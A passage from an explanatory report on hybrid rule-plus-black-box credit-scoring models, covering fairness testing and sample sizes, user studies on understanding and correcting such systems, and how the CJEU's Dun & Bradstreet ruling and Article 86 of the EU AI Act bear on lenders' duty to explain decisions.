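2. On the cases that the rules decide, count the rules' errors and the black box's errors for each group.
3. Count how many people in each group get a reason, with approvals and refusals counted separately.
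4. Check any post-hoc explainer on the passed-on cases alone, and let it query the whole hybrid.
5. Run the system on applications from a different period, such as a past recession, and keep counting coverage and errors after launch.

The group test needs more data than the overall one, so harm to the smaller group is easier to miss. Suppose that among the 100 covered members of group B, the rules are wrong about eight people the black box gets right, and the black box is wrong about two people the rules get right. The difference is six points, with a standard error of about three, so it could be chance. With 400 covered members of B, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points. But only one applicant in ten is a covered member of B, so the lender would need about 4,000 test applications.

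### Do people understand and correct these systems better?

Wang and Lin cite a user study by Pan and colleagues in which the balance people chose between transparency and predictive performance varied greatly with the task and the model. This supports offering several hybrids instead of one. But people's choices don't show whether they understand the system or notice its mistakes.

Two experiments described earlier come closer, but neither tested a hybrid. Ismail and colleagues' participants predicted a system's behaviour better from readable formulas than from SHAP explanations, but the system with the formulas had no black box behind it, so the result applies at most to the cases that a hybrid decides by rules. The students who rated PIE models gave lower ratings when the black box supplied a large share of the prediction. But part of every PIE prediction is opaque, whereas a hybrid gives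 some applicants a complete reason and others almost none. Nobody can infer from those ratings how the two groups would feel.

Neither experiment measured whether people correct a system's errors, and a hybrid could plausibly make them better or worse at it. Officers who read the rules may catch bad ones. They may also trust the whole system because the part they can read looks sensible, and then accept the ensemble's decisions without checking them. A bank could find out by planting mistakes both in applications the rules decide and in those passed to the ensemble, then counting how many of each its officers catch. It should also give the same applications to another group of officers using the ensemble alone, so that it can compare the detection rates.

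### What the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires

The law requires some of these explanations. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in case C-203/22 on what a company must tell someone whom an automated system has assessed. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes how a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, by withholding "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing this decision asked the CJEU what the company had to provide.

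The CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The court added that it could be appropriate to say how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. Covington's *CJEU clarifies GDPR rights on automated decision making and trade secrets* (2025), a law firm's summary, quotes the judgment as also rejecting a detailed description of every step, because it would not be concise and intelligible.

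The press release does not discuss hybrid models, so how the ruling applies to them has to be inferred. The bank seems well placed to explain its decisions for the 600 applicants whose cases the rules decide. The rule shows which data the bank used and how, and it is the procedure the bank "actually applied", which a surrogate can only estimate. The bank would also have to explain the rule's terms, such as which debts count.

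For the other 400, the explanation "no rule applied" would probably be insufficient, because it covers only the few items that the rules check and omits the sixty-odd that the ensemble uses. High transparency does not help here, because each applicant has an individual right to an explanation, and a bank cannot satisfy that right by explaining most of its decisions to other people. Counterfactuals are the most promising supplement, since the CJEU itself suggests something like them. The bank may still have to say which data the ensemble used and how.

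Trade secrets do not remove the duty to explain. According to the CJEU, a company that considers the information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. One claimed advantage of hybrids is that a bank can build rules around a vendor's black box without learning how it works. For cases the rules pass on to the black box, the vendor might still have to disclose its workings to an authority.

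An explanation is also meant to help people dispute a decision. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, an analysis of the ruling, connects it to the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. If those rights apply to the bank's automated decisions, they apply to the 600 cases that rules settle as well as the 400 passed on. A bank that concentrated its officers on the 400 would still need some for applicants who wanted to challenge a rule.

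*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) reports that scholars disagree about whether the GDPR grants a full right to explanation or only a limited right to be informed. The regulation explicitly mentions explanation only in recital 71, which is part of its preamble. The paper also describes similar rights in the Consumer Credit Directive and Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, so a lender may have to comply with all three laws.

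### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including access to essential services, the heading that covers credit scoring.

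Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that it kept 2 August 2026 as the general date and moved only provisions with dates of their own. The amended text on EUR-Lex postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The postponement does not cover Article 86 because that article is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows.

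It is less certain whether an applicant can already rely on Article 86, because it concerns high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections. If a high-risk system is already in service when those sections take effect, the amended Act applies to its operator only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Separate rules cover systems intended for public authorities. On a literal reading, a bank that launched a hybrid in 2026 and did not significantly change its design might stay outside Article 86 even after December 2027. Courts and regulators will have to settle both points.

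If Article 86 does apply, a bank using a hybrid can explain the system's role precisely, because it can say whether a rule or the black box produced the output. It can easily state the main elements of a decision made by a rule, but this is hard when the black box decided. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Telling a refused applicant that no rule applied would not meet that standard.

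Handing the 400 to officers would probably not avoid the duty to explain if the officers still saw the ensemble's score. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" an AI system's output, and does not require the system to decide alone. It applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right, so it may be most useful in cases like these, where a person signs the decision and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply.
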